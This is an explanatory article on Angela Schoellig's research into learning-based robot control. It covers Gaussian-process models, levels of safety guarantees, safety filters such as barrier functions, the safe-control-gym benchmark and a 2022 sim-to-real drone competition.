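# Angela Schoellig on guarantees and performance for learned robot controllers

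## Why Schoellig wants control theory and machine learning combined

Angela Schoellig is a German-born roboticist at the Technical University of Munich who studies how robots can learn from data and still meet safety requirements. She earned her doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2013 and then joined the University of Toronto, where she worked on drones and self-driving cars. Her team there won the North American AutoDrive Challenge, a self-driving competition, four times. According to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, she became a professor in Munich in April 2022. Her chair is called "Safety, Performance and Reliability for Learning Systems", and the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Angela P. Schoellig* lists it as endowed by the chipmaker Infineon. She has also coordinated the Robotics Institute Germany since 2024.

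Since at least 2016, Schoellig has argued that robots outside factories need both machine learning and control theory. Machine learning fits a rule or a model to data. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a machine by feedback; a 2018 lecture slide by Schoellig and Berkenkamp defines it as the "science of feedback". She outlines the argument in her talks and details it in two long joint papers: a survey, *Safe Learning in Robotics* by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), on which she is the last author, and a tutorial, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (October 2026).

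### A drone in the wind

Take a drone that has to hover two metres from a wall in gusty wind. Many times a second its sensors measure its state, meaning its position, speed and tilt, and a rule turns that state into the next command to the rotors. Control engineers call the rule a controller, while machine-learning researchers call it a policy. The command moves the drone, the wind moves it too, and the next measurement starts the cycle again. Robot and controller running together in this way form a closed loop. With k counting the steps, Schoellig and colleagues write it as

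xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), with uₖ = π(xₖ).

Here x is the state, u the command, w a disturbance such as wind, π the controller, and f the dynamics, meaning how the robot really moves.

A constraint is a condition on states or commands that the robot must not break, such as staying at least half a metre from the wall or never commanding more thrust than a rotor can produce. Stability means the drone stays near its hovering point, or returns there after a gust. Performance is how well the drone does its task, for example its average distance from the hovering point. A drone can meet one of these requirements and fail another. It may be stable but hit the wall on its way back, or stay well clear of the wall but hover badly.

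A guarantee is a proved statement about the closed loop that holds if its assumptions hold. For example, an engineer might prove that a drone never comes within half a metre of a wall in winds of up to eight metres a second. If the wind reaches twelve, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Why robots have to learn

In *Safe Learning Control for Mobile Robots*, the abstract of a talk on 25 April 2016, Schoellig (2016) contrasted early industrial robots with a new generation meant to work for long periods in uncertain surroundings, next to people. She called machine learning "indispensable" if those robots are "to achieve high performance". In another abstract, undated but probably from about 2017, she made the stronger claim that robots need learning not just to perform well but "to successfully execute their task".

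In 2019 she made the argument to a machine-learning audience in a keynote at the Conference on Robot Learning in Osaka. The abstract, in the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *Watch Angela Schoellig’s keynote at CoRL2019*, gives the reason more exactly. Robot algorithms have relied largely on what engineers know beforehand about the robot and its environment, and that knowledge is not enough in unpredictable places. She used almost the same text for two later talks, *Machine Learning for Robotics* on 28 February 2020 (Schoellig, 2020) and *Safe Learning in Robotics*, which shares its title with the survey, on 3 February 2022. In all three abstracts she also criticizes robot learning for producing results mostly on single tasks, in simulation or in the laboratory.

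Schoellig makes her case most plainly in a May 2022 interview in TUM's *Humboldt Professorships for Angela Schoellig and Daniel Rückert* (2022). She said that robots used to do only what people had programmed them to do, but that learning might one day let them steer a car safely through chaotic city traffic in any weather.

Control engineers also have older methods for handling unknowns, and Schoellig and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have long used data to fill gaps in their models. Adaptive control adjusts the controller while the robot runs. It can cope with a parcel of unknown weight because the engineer knows the equation and is missing only the weight. It is less useful for turbulence near a wall, where nobody has the equation. Robust control instead fixes one controller in advance for every disturbance within a known bound. Brunke and colleagues object that designing for the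 worst case usually gives poor performance. For example, the drone would have to stay far from the wall all day because of a gust that comes once a week.

The 2016 claim about high performance has good support, but whether the stronger claim holds depends on the task. For example, a drone that delivers parcels of unknown weight in light wind may not need machine learning.

### Why data alone is not enough

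One could go further and learn the whole controller from data. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulation of it tries commands and receives rewards, and the algorithm shifts the controller towards commands that brought higher rewards. Under the heading "Why machine learning?", Schoellig and colleagues credit this method, together with synthetic data and massive parallel computing, with extending control to problems that are high-dimensional and far from smooth, such as autonomous drone racing and four-legged walking.

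According to the tutorial's "Why control?" section, purely data-driven models often fail to meet strict safety requirements and may need more data than is practical to collect on a real machine. Collecting data on the drone is risky because an algorithm that improves by trying new commands will sometimes fly it into the wall. Training in a simulator avoids real crashes, but simulated wind differs from real wind, so engineers randomly vary the simulator's conditions during training to help the controller cope with a range of them. According to the tutorial, this covers part of the mismatch but reduces performance by an amount that is hard to know in advance.

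Brunke and colleagues hold that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the statement of the problem. A thousand flights without a crash are good evidence that a drone will fly safely in similar conditions, but proving that it can handle the next gust requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how strong the gust can be or how quickly the forces on the drone can change. Control theory has theorems that use such assumptions to prove properties of the closed loop. Reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics has no equivalent, and the tutorial's overview of methods lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

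The strength of this argument depends on whether the application needs a proof. For a racing drone above a safety net, lap times may be all that matters, and reinforcement learning has a strong record there. The case for a proof is much stronger when robots work near people, though a proof holds only if its assumptions do. Schoellig told TUM in the same 2022 interview that "guaranteeing safety is extremely difficult", adding that people make errors too.

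According to her colleagues, she has also doubted that success with language carries over to the physical world. The Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Angela Schöllig Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026) summarises her contribution to the newspaper's May 2026 feature as saying that AI systems do well at complex cognitive tasks but lack a basic, intuitive understanding of the physical world. The wording is the centre's, and the summary gives no evidence for the claim.

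### Known physics plus a learned correction

The combination she favours is called learning-based control: machine learning inside a control-theoretic design, in order to keep properties that one can prove. Its simplest form is a model in two parts. Schoellig and colleagues write

f̂(x, u) = f̂ₙ(x, u) + f̂ₗ(x, u),

where f̂ is the engineer's model of the true dynamics f. The nominal part f̂ₙ holds what is known beforehand. For the drone that is gravity, its mass and the thrust of its rotors. The learned part f̂ₗ holds what the physics leaves out, such as the push of air thrown back by the wall.

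Fitting the learned part is straightforward in principle. Suppose the nominal model predicts that the drone will be moving at 1.9 metres a second at the next step, and the sensors then measure 1.7. The difference, −0.2, is stored with the state and command that produced it as one training example. A regression method learns from many such examples to predict the difference in states it has not seen, and the controller plans with the sum of the nominal model and the learned part. Where engineers know nothing about the dynamics, they set the nominal model f̂ₙ to zero and learn everything. Brunke and colleagues use the same split for the dynamics, and also for the task's cost function and safety constraints, since those may be partly unknown too.

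The split saves data because the algorithm does not have to learn gravity from scratch. It also helps with the proof. Some error always remains in f̂ₗ, but if the engineer can bound it, the error can be treated in the analysis as another disturbance, like wind. The guarantee then depends on how well the engineer can bound that error.

This is where Gaussian processes come in, and Schoellig named them in the 2016 abstract as the learning method her group was combining with control. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The engineer first chooses a kernel κ, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points should resemble each other. Let z be a new pair of state and command, Γ the list of differences measured so far, K the kernel values among the measured points, K_z those between the measured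 points and z, and Σ_w the noise. Then

predicted correction = K_zᵀ (K + Σ_w)⁻¹ Γ

variance = κ(z, z) − K_zᵀ (K + Σ_w)⁻¹ K_z.

With common kernels that decrease with distance, K_z shrinks towards zero far from all the data. The predicted correction then also approaches zero, leaving only the nominal physics model's prediction, and the variance returns to its starting value. A controller can use this variance directly. Brunke and colleagues describe work on quadrotors, drones with four rotors, in which the controller multiplied the learned correction by a factor between zero and one, with zero for low confidence in the Gaussian process.

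In the tutorial's worked example, a simulated car drives over bumpy ground. The algorithm learns the height of the terrain from noisy measurements that leave a gap, and a well-tuned Gaussian process gives a wide band of uncertainty over that gap. The car has to reach a goal without exceeding a speed of 0.6. Its controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and plans again (model predictive control), keeping the predicted speed plus β standard deviations below the limit. With β = 0 the car broke the speed limit. With β = 2 the violations subsided, but the total penalty, mainly for distance from the goal, went up. When the algorithm received extra measurements from inside the gap, the penalty at β = 2 came down again, without violations. The example is a teaching exercise on a one-dimensional road, so it is little evidence of how the method performs on a real vehicle,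 but it does show that Schoellig expects the margin to protect the constraint and more data to let the margin shrink.

In the same example, a Gaussian process with badly chosen kernel settings gave wrong predictions with a narrow uncertainty band, and a controller that relied on that band would have been unsafe. The uncertainty estimate depends on prior assumptions, which is awkward for a method valued for indicating what the data do not cover.

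The model also has practical limits. The computing time needed to fit it typically grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. The model predicts one step ahead, and chaining its predictions over a longer plan requires approximations. Neural networks work better with large data sets, but Schoellig and colleagues still describe getting reliable uncertainty estimates from them as a non-trivial problem.

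### Two communities, one problem

The combination is natural, but it needed an advocate partly because the two fields use different terms for the same things. Reinforcement-learning researchers use "action" for what control engineers call an "input". They maximise a reward, while control engineers minimise a cost, which is equivalent after a change of sign. Control engineers usually write the dynamics as an equation with a disturbance in it, while reinforcement-learning researchers write the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These two forms are also equivalent.

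According to Brunke and colleagues, control theory traditionally starts from a given model and provides guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning starts with little or no model, takes random actions at first and improves from there. This makes it adaptable but leaves it without formal guarantees.

When control engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers both use a model of the dynamics, they use it for different purposes. Schoellig and colleagues write that in traditional control, the model usually comes from physics and is used to prove stability and safety. In model-based reinforcement learning, researchers mostly learn the model from data and use it to reduce the number of real trials. Given a good model of wind near a wall, a control engineer would calculate how far a gust can push the drone. A reinforcement-learning researcher might use the model to simulate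 thousands of flights and train the controller on those. But some reinforcement-learning methods also use the model to look ahead before each action, which the tutorial describes as a form of model predictive control.

The 2021 survey, published in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* in 2022, was written for researchers from either field, with a stated focus on "unifying the language and frameworks". It defines a single problem for both fields, which is to use prior knowledge and recorded data to find the controller that minimises a cost under uncertain dynamics while respecting safety constraints. The constraints can be strict, probabilistic or only encouraged, which gives the survey a common scale for methods that previously lacked one. Schoellig and her co-authors also called for shared benchmarks.

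Schoellig's other contribution has been to bring researchers together. In 2016 she, Melanie Zeilinger and Sebastian Trimpe organised a session on learning-based control at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading conference in the field. Her Toronto group had two papers in it, according to the Dynamic Systems Lab's *We are organizing a second invited session on Learning-Based Control*. One used Gaussian processes to learn the states from which an uncertain system will return to its target. By 2025 the series had grown to 30 sessions and 182 papers from more than 100 institutions.

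Those numbers show that control researchers took up learning, but they show much less about whether machine learning researchers took up control, since the sessions were at a control conference. Schoellig has also worked on the learning side, and her biography at the Technical University of Munich lists her as program chair of the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning.

The 2026 tutorial marks ten years of the sessions and reviews the field. It has eleven authors at five universities. The four session organisers (Schoellig, Zeilinger, Trimpe and Matthias Müller) are the lead authors, and Siqi Zhou led the coordination and writing, so not every sentence can be read as Schoellig's own. One of its proposals extends her earlier argument. In 2016 she spoke of adding learning to established control methods. Now that learned controllers need less and less prior knowledge, the tutorial also proposes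 bringing control into the training itself, by using stability and constraint satisfaction to steer what the algorithm learns. Schoellig and her co-authors expect this to reduce the data needed for training and make the resulting controllers more reliable, but they present it as a direction for research.

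## Which guarantees a learned controller can carry

### Three levels of safety

"Safe" may mean that a robot never breaks a constraint, or merely that its training discouraged it from doing so. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety and give a formula for each. They write a constraint as a number c that must not exceed zero. If a drone has to stay at least half a metre from a wall, c is 0.5 minus its distance from the wall in metres, which is positive only when the drone is too close.

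At safety level III, the strictest, the constraint holds at every step k:

cₖ ≤ 0 for all k.

At level II it holds at each step with at least a stated probability p, such as 99%:

Pr(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p.

Level I only encourages the robot to meet the constraint. One version permits a violation of size ε but adds a penalty to the cost that the controller minimises:

cₖ ≤ ε, with a penalty that is zero only when ε = 0.

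Another version, common in reinforcement learning, limits the expected total over a run of N steps. Here c measures the violation at each step and d is a budget:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁] ≤ d, with n = N.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such a budget still allows rare catastrophes. A drone that hits the wall once in ten thousand flights could still average well under the budget.

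Level II is also weaker than a figure like 99% suggests. If a drone meets its constraint with 99% probability at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At 50 commands a second, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds. The true chance may be much higher because real errors are rarely independent. A drone with a bad model of the air near the wall will go wrong there repeatedly and fly cleanly elsewhere. An engineer who wants 99% over all 1,000 steps can limit the failure probability at each step to one in 100,000, which is enough whether or not the steps are independent.

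Brunke and colleagues sort the methods they review into three families:

- Methods that start from a model of the robot and learn what it leaves out reach level II or III.
- Reinforcement learning with added safety terms reaches level I. It usually has no prior model of the robot, and sometimes has to learn the constraints as well.
- Methods that certify a learned controller from outside, for example by correcting its commands, typically reach level II or III. They too need a prior model.

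### What each method needs and yields

Schoellig and colleagues' tutorial lists in more detail what each method requires and which guarantees it can support. The table below condenses part of that list.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | Guarantees it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression for the dynamics | A linear structure or a fixed set of nonlinear terms | Stability and constraints, for bounded errors or with a stated probability |
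| Gaussian process for the dynamics | A prior mean, a kernel and a noise model | Constraints with a stated probability; stability under further conditions |
| Neural network for the dynamics | A network design, sometimes with physical structure | Stability, if the network's output cannot change too sharply |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward and a definition of states and commands | "None intrinsic" |
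| Model-based reinforcement learning | The same, sometimes with structure for the model | Safety through added parts, such as a safety filter |
| Imitation of an expert | Human demonstrations or an existing controller to copy | Constraints, if safety margins or corrections absorb the copying error |

Methods that require more prior knowledge generally support stronger guarantees. "None intrinsic" means that nothing in model-free reinforcement learning proves that the resulting controller is safe. The controller may still be safe, and an engineer can add a guarantee from outside the training method.

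The probability in a Gaussian-process guarantee depends on the assumed prior and noise. If the kernel is badly chosen, a constraint that holds with 95% probability in the model may hold much less often on the robot. Brunke and colleagues add that the approximations used to plan several steps ahead can also lead to violations of the probabilistic constraint.

For stability, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the robot must return to that state. A learned model is never exact, so the provable statement is usually weaker:

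‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k) + γ(largest ‖w‖ so far).

x̄ is the desired state, such as the drone's hovering point, and w includes wind and the model's error. The β term depends on where the drone started and fades with time, leaving the γ term, which grows with the largest disturbance. The drone therefore returns to a region around its hovering point, and a more accurate model makes that region smaller.

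An engineer can bound a neural network's error by limiting how steeply its output changes. If the limit is L, two inputs that differ by 0.1 give outputs that differ by at most 0.1L. One training method enforces this limit by rescaling each layer's weights. Brunke and colleagues caution that many of the resulting stability proofs require the robot's dynamics to have a particular mathematical form.

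### How a safety filter works

A safety filter can add a constraint guarantee to almost any controller, including one from model-free reinforcement learning. It sits between the controller and the motors and keeps the robot in a safe set, a set of states from which it can keep meeting its constraints forever. A robot can meet its constraints now and still be outside the safe set. For example, a drone that must stay at least half a metre from a wall meets that limit at 0.6 metres, but if it is flying towards the wall at five metres a second, it can no longer brake in time.

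At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It receives the robot's current state and the command that the learned controller proposes.
2. It uses a model to predict the next state, allowing for every error within an assumed bound.
3. If all the predicted states lie in the safe set, it passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise it sends the closest command that keeps all of them in the safe set.

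Written as an optimisation problem, the filter chooses the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to f̂(x, u) + w ∈ S for every w ∈ W,

where u_des is the proposed command, f̂ the model, S the safe set and W the set of errors the engineer considers possible.

Schoellig and colleagues describe three ways to build such a filter, which differ mainly in how they represent the safe set and when they do the computing.

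**Reachability analysis** computes the safe set before the robot starts. It starts from the states that break a constraint and works backwards to find every state from which the robot cannot avoid them. The resulting safe set is close to the largest possible, so the filter intervenes only when it has to. But the computation uses a grid over all states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, while the twelve variables of a typical drone model need 10²⁴. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. Neural networks can approximate the result for larger systems, but the formal guarantee is lost.

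**A control barrier function** describes the safe set by a formula b(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The filter then only has to check one condition on the next step:

b(xₖ₊₁) − b(xₖ) ≥ −α(b(xₖ)),

where α is a function that limits how much of the remaining margin the robot may use up at once. This is cheap to compute during operation. The difficulty is finding a valid b for a nonlinear robot, which engineers cannot in general automate. The set they find is usually smaller than the largest safe set, so the filter blocks some commands that would have been safe.

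At every step, **a predictive safety filter** looks for a backup plan that begins with the proposed command and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe, such as a steady hover. If it finds one, the command goes through and the rest of the plan becomes the fallback for the next step. The filter avoids computing the whole safe set, but the robot's computer must solve a planning problem many times a second, and this problem is hard for nonlinear robots.

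According to the tutorial, reachability suits robots with few state variables, barrier functions suit robots for which engineers can find a valid one, and predictive filters suit robots with enough onboard computing power.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. A cart moves along a track according to

x′ = x + 0.1u + w,

where x is its position in metres, x′ its position one step later, u the command and w the model error. The cart must not pass x = 2.4. Its margin is b = 2.4 − x, and a barrier-function filter enforces b′ ≥ 0.5b, so the cart may use up at most half of its margin in one step. The cart is at x = 2.2, and the learned controller proposes u = 2.

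Suppose the model has no error. The margin is 0.2, so the next margin must be at least 0.1, which means x′ ≤ 2.3. Since x′ = 2.2 + 0.1u, the filter allows at most u = 1.

Now suppose the engineer knows only that the error is at most 0.05 in either direction. In the worst case x′ = 2.2 + 0.1u + 0.05, so the filter allows at most u = 0.5, which halves the cart's command even though the error may not occur.

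If the true error is 0.2, the cart ends up at 2.2 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 2.45, past the limit. The filter's calculation was correct, but the guarantee failed because the assumed error bound was too small. A bound of 0.2 would have prevented the violation by requiring u ≤ −1, which makes the cart back away. If the motor cannot run in reverse, no command satisfies the rule. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list this kind of infeasibility among the main open problems of barrier methods, along with deadlock.

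Choosing the bound is difficult in practice too. Schoellig's group tested a predictive filter on a small real drone in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). The largest model error they measured was 0.1267, but because the data contained many outliers, they set the filter's bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. They also softened the constraints on the drone's state so that the filter could always find a solution. These were sensible engineering choices, but they meant that the flights no longer met the conditions for a level III guarantee. Brunke and colleagues had already noted in their survey that engineers can hardly verify such assumptions before the robot operates.

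### Whether guarantees cost performance

Schoellig and colleagues accept that strict constraints can be infeasible or too conservative under uncertainty. Many designs therefore use soft constraints, which penalize violations instead of forbidding them. For convex problems, which are comparatively easy to solve, a large enough penalty gives the same solution as the strict constraint whenever the strict problem has one.

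Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how much a filter reduces a controller's performance. In simulation, a drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with a maximum score of 250 for staying exactly on the path. A controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 222.1 on average. When the researchers added the filter after training, the score fell to 200.2, a loss of about 10%. A controller trained without the filter may repeatedly propose forbidden commands, and the filter's corrections make the flight jerky.

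They then trained the controller with the filter correcting its commands. The reward penalized large corrections, and each practice flight began in a state the filter could certify as safe. The score with the filter rose to 214.1. Some of the remaining loss may come from the constraint rather than the filter, since the permitted area was 5% smaller than the path.

The improvement in score is modest. Results varied by about 14 to 17 points around each average, and ordinary training with a small penalty for violations scored 210.3. On the real drone, training with the filter raised the score from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375, but ordinary training with a penalty scored 311.7.

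The benefit during training was much clearer. In simulation, ordinary training without a penalty broke the constraints in 82.8% of steps, compared with 0.22% for training with the filter. This difference would matter a lot if the robot had to learn on real hardware. However, the filter made each training step in that simulation take about five times as long, and the controller came to depend on it. Without the filter, the score fell sharply to 31.2.

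A simpler example in the tutorial also favours filtering. A cart has to swing up a pole and balance it by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing, while keeping its position between −1 and 2.4. With a barrier-function filter active throughout training, the cart stayed within its limits and the algorithm reached high scores in fewer trials than the unfiltered version. The filtered version may have learned faster because it spent less time outside the permitted range. The example shows that a filter can speed up learning, but a single simulated teaching example is not enough to establish that it usually will.

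Oh and colleagues, a group based mainly at Princeton, proved more generally that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance below that of the best controller that never breaks the constraints. They call a filter perfect if it uses the largest safe set and changes a command only when the command would take the robot out of that set.

In this argument, the filter is part of the robot's environment. A perfect filter never changes a safe command, so the best safe controller behaves the same with the filter as without it. No controller can perform better with the filter, because only safe commands reach the motors. A learning algorithm that finds the best controller with the filter in place has therefore found the best safe controller.

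The theorem compares safe controllers only with each other, so the safety constraint can still reduce performance. If the fastest route passes 30 centimetres from the wall, a half-metre limit will slow down even a drone with a perfect filter. Engineers usually can't build a perfect filter, for the same reasons that reachability analysis takes so much computation.

Oh and colleagues' experiments used approximations on a simulated car. The first version checked each command by simulating whether the car could still reach a safe stop, and it had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network's estimate of the safe set and had some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both versions matched or exceeded the unfiltered methods' scores. The first version could rely on stopping because a stationary car is safe, but a walking robot cannot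 simply stop in mid-stride.

The evidence suggests that much of the performance loss comes from avoidable causes, such as adding the filter after training or using too small a safe set. The loss from a cautious error bound is harder to remove, because reducing it requires better data or a better model.

### Strong performance without proofs

Some of the most impressive robots have no such proof. The tutorial's examples from reinforcement learning are champion-level drone racing by Kaufmann and colleagues in 2023 and four-legged walking by Rudin and colleagues in 2022. A common method is to train in randomly varied simulations. Brunke and colleagues describe a drone that learned to fly by camera entirely in simulated scenes with randomised properties, which improved its collision avoidance in the real world.

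Advocates of this approach can argue that proofs are least available where learning is most useful. A walking robot has many joints and keeps making and breaking contact with the ground, so computing reachability on a grid is infeasible and a valid barrier function is hard to find. Kushwaha and Biron likewise conclude that robots with many state variables or incomplete sensor information remain the main obstacle for methods based on Lyapunov and barrier functions. A provable controller is of little use if nobody can build it and one without a proof walks well.

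Schoellig and colleagues do not dispute the results, but they point out that randomised training gives up some performance, and that it is hard to know beforehand how much. A controller that can handle both a light and a heavy drone may fly each of them less well than a controller made for that drone.

This criticism is fair, but it also applies to filters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had to run the experiment to learn that their filter reduced performance by about 10%. Safety is the stronger argument for a guarantee, because an engineer with a valid filter can state before the first flight which errors the drone will withstand, and can check the measured errors against that limit during operation. Randomised training also covers a stated range of conditions, but a drone with good average results in that range could still crash there.

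The two approaches are also becoming harder to separate. Besides the drone trained with a safety filter, the tutorial cites work on humanoid robots in which a Lyapunov function shapes the reward so that the learning algorithm favours stable movement. On the survey's scale, such a reward only encourages stable movement, and a guarantee for the finished controller would need a separate proof.

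## Why she asks for shared benchmarks and tests on real robots

### Results that nobody can compare

Suppose one group publishes a controller that keeps a drone within ten centimetres of its path, and another publishes one that earns 9,000 reward points in a simulated walking task. Readers can't tell from the two papers which method would fly the drone better, or how much data and prior knowledge each would need.

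Brunke and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the two fields for their survey. Reinforcement-learning researchers tested mostly in simulation, sometimes on grid worlds, where the robot is just a marker that moves between squares. Some simulators included safety constraints and disturbances, but none combined a single interface for both fields with access to what engineers know about the robot's dynamics. Even within reinforcement learning, results are hard to compare because they can depend on parameter settings or the random seed, according to earlier work cited in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021).

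The survey therefore called for simulated tests that are simple enough to adopt, realistic enough to represent real robots, and easy for researchers from both fields to use. The tests should also provide useful measures, such as how much data each method needs.

### How safe-control-gym works

Schoellig's group built such a test suite and released it as open-source software. It simulates three systems: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller has to hold the system at a target state or make it follow a path, such as a circle or a figure of eight.

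The software extends Gym, OpenAI's widely used interface for reinforcement learning. Through Gym, a learning algorithm sends a command and receives the next measurement and a reward, but no equations. A control engineer would start from the equations. For the drone that moves up and down, the equation is

z̈ = T/m − g,

where z is the height, T the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The thrust for hovering follows at once: T = mg. A model-free algorithm has to find it by trial and error.

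safe-control-gym supplies these equations in symbolic form, as formulas that a program can differentiate and use in an optimisation. It does the same for the constraints and the cost. Yuan and colleagues compared it with three other safety-focused suites, and none of those offered symbolic models.

The suite can also score both fields' methods on one scale. With x* and u* as the target state and command, the cost of a run is

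J = ½ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)ᵀ Q (xᵢ − xᵢ*) + ½ Σ (uᵢ − uᵢ*)ᵀ R (uᵢ − uᵢ*),

where the matrices Q and R set how much errors in the state and in the commands count. The control methods minimise J and the reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise −J.

Researchers can then make the test harder. They can randomise the starting state, the drone's mass or the length of the pole, add noise or sudden jolts to commands and measurements, or push the robot with a force that imitates wind. A configuration file records the settings so another group can repeat the test.

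### What the 2021 comparison found

Yuan and colleagues used the suite to compare a standard controller from control theory, a learning-based predictive controller with a Gaussian process, and two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. They gave the Gaussian-process controller a model whose parameters were "overestimated by 150%". After learning from data, it stabilised the pole almost exactly as the standard controller did with the correct parameters. PPO and SAC also stabilised the pole, but they oscillated slowly about the path when flying the drone in a circle.

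The largest difference was in how much data the controllers needed. Before training, the Gaussian-process controller already performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It then reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. With enough data, PPO and SAC both caught up on the cart-pole, and PPO also caught up on the drone.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to the prior model, even though that model was wrong. The result therefore reflects the value of prior knowledge at least as much as the quality of the learning method, and it doesn't count the work of deriving the model. How much the gap matters also depends on whether the robot learns on real hardware or in simulation. On a real drone, 1,000 seconds is about 17 minutes of flying with a half-trained controller. The suite simulates 10 to 20 times faster than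 real time, so the same experience takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

To assess safety, the researchers measured the fraction of time the cart-pole broke a constraint. The Gaussian-process controller and a learned barrier-function filter needed far fewer training examples to reduce violations than PPO with a "safety layer", a learned component that corrects unsafe commands. After training, all three broke constraints about equally often. Plain PPO improved too but did not match the two methods that started from a model.

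No controller was best overall in the robustness tests. The controllers with a model handled a changed pole length better than model-free reinforcement learning did. An algorithm trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands handled noisy commands well but did worse when the pole length changed. Robustness to one disturbance is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

These results are five years old, and Yuan and colleagues did not try to find the best settings for each algorithm. Simulation has also become much faster. Schoellig and colleagues cite Crazyflow, a 2026 drone simulator from her group that runs on graphics processors. A gap of 1,000 simulated seconds now matters little for a controller that can be trained entirely in simulation, but it still matters where engineers have no good simulator.

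### Better measures and open code

In the 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and her co-authors ask for benchmarks that reflect what deployment requires. Besides task performance, they want researchers to compare:

- the prior knowledge a method requires
- sample complexity, meaning how much data it needs
- inference time, meaning how long the controller takes to compute a command
- robustness, safety and generalization.

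The list improves on the group's own 2021 comparison, which had no score for prior knowledge or inference time. It does not weight the criteria, however, so if one controller needs less data and another computes faster, researchers still have to decide which matters more for the robot in question.

Comparisons also need code that other people can run. Of the 182 papers in the conference sessions on learning-based control, the tutorial counts 38 with open code, or 20.9%. Its authors call this encouraging but see "substantial room for improvement". They looked for links in the abstracts and for GitHub repositories whose description gave the paper's preprint number. This method misses code published elsewhere or without that number, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

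Schoellig's group also studied code release in a 2024 article for *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*. According to the abstract in Dynamic Systems Lab's *Safe Robot Learning*, the share of papers with code at major machine-learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021. The most cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, consistently came with code. Strong groups may be more likely to release code, so this doesn't show that releasing it makes a paper influential. The better argument for open code is that it lets others check the result.

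### Why simulation does not settle the matter

Humanoid robots performed martial-arts moves at China's New Year celebrations in early 2026. At a press briefing on 4 March, the moderator suggested that researchers had not been very impressed. According to the transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Stand der Robotikforschung in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), Schoellig disagreed and called the show very impressive, partly because so many robots had to work reliably on one stage.

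But she added that engineers can train and test such movements in a good simulation of the individual robot. Contact with the environment is much harder, she said, because simulations often represent complex situations poorly, including what a robot senses when it grips something. She had seen very little such contact in the Chinese shows and called it the next big step.

The physics supports her view. A dancing robot mostly deals with its own body and a flat floor, both of which its makers know well. But when a gripper closes on a cup, the contact force rises from zero almost instantly, and it depends on friction, softness and the exact point of contact. A small error in the simulated friction can determine whether the cup slips.

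Video does not fill the gap either. Schoellig pointed out that it does not show what a person feels when gripping a cup, and she expects developers to combine video, simulation and data from real robots. Oliver Brock, a roboticist at the Technical University of Berlin, added at the same briefing that a thousand demonstrations of one task contain much the same information and leave out what can go wrong. A thousand similar tests may likewise miss the unusual case that causes an accident.

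Hardware tests can also confirm a simulated result. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew their controllers on a real drone, the one trained with the safety filter again followed its path better and more smoothly than the one trained without it.

### The 2022 drone competition

Schoellig's group also organised the Safe Robot Learning Competition, a public test of how well controllers transfer from simulation to hardware. It ran at IROS 2022, a major robotics conference. According to the Dynamic Systems Lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, one aim was to compare control and reinforcement learning directly. Thirty-six teams registered and nine took part in the final phase.

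Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, describe the design. Each team wrote software to fly a Crazyflie, a drone small enough to sit on a hand, through a series of gates to a target without hitting anything. The software learned a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it. There were four levels in simulation, followed by flights in Toronto:

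- At level 0, the teams knew everything about the drone and the course.
- Level 1 randomised the drone's mass and inertia.
- Level 2 also moved the gates and obstacles.
- Level 3 changed all of these between attempts.

The organisers first checked the simulator against real flights. They flew seven test controllers 30 times each, over distances from under 2 to over 10 metres, and the real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 centimetres on average.

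At every level, the best three teams received 20, 10 and 5 points for safe and fast flight, and the same points for using little data and computing time. The table shows each team's total from all five rounds.

| Team | Safe and fast flight | Data and computing efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H², Singapore | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekuflie, Argentina | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC, China | 60 | 25 | 85 |

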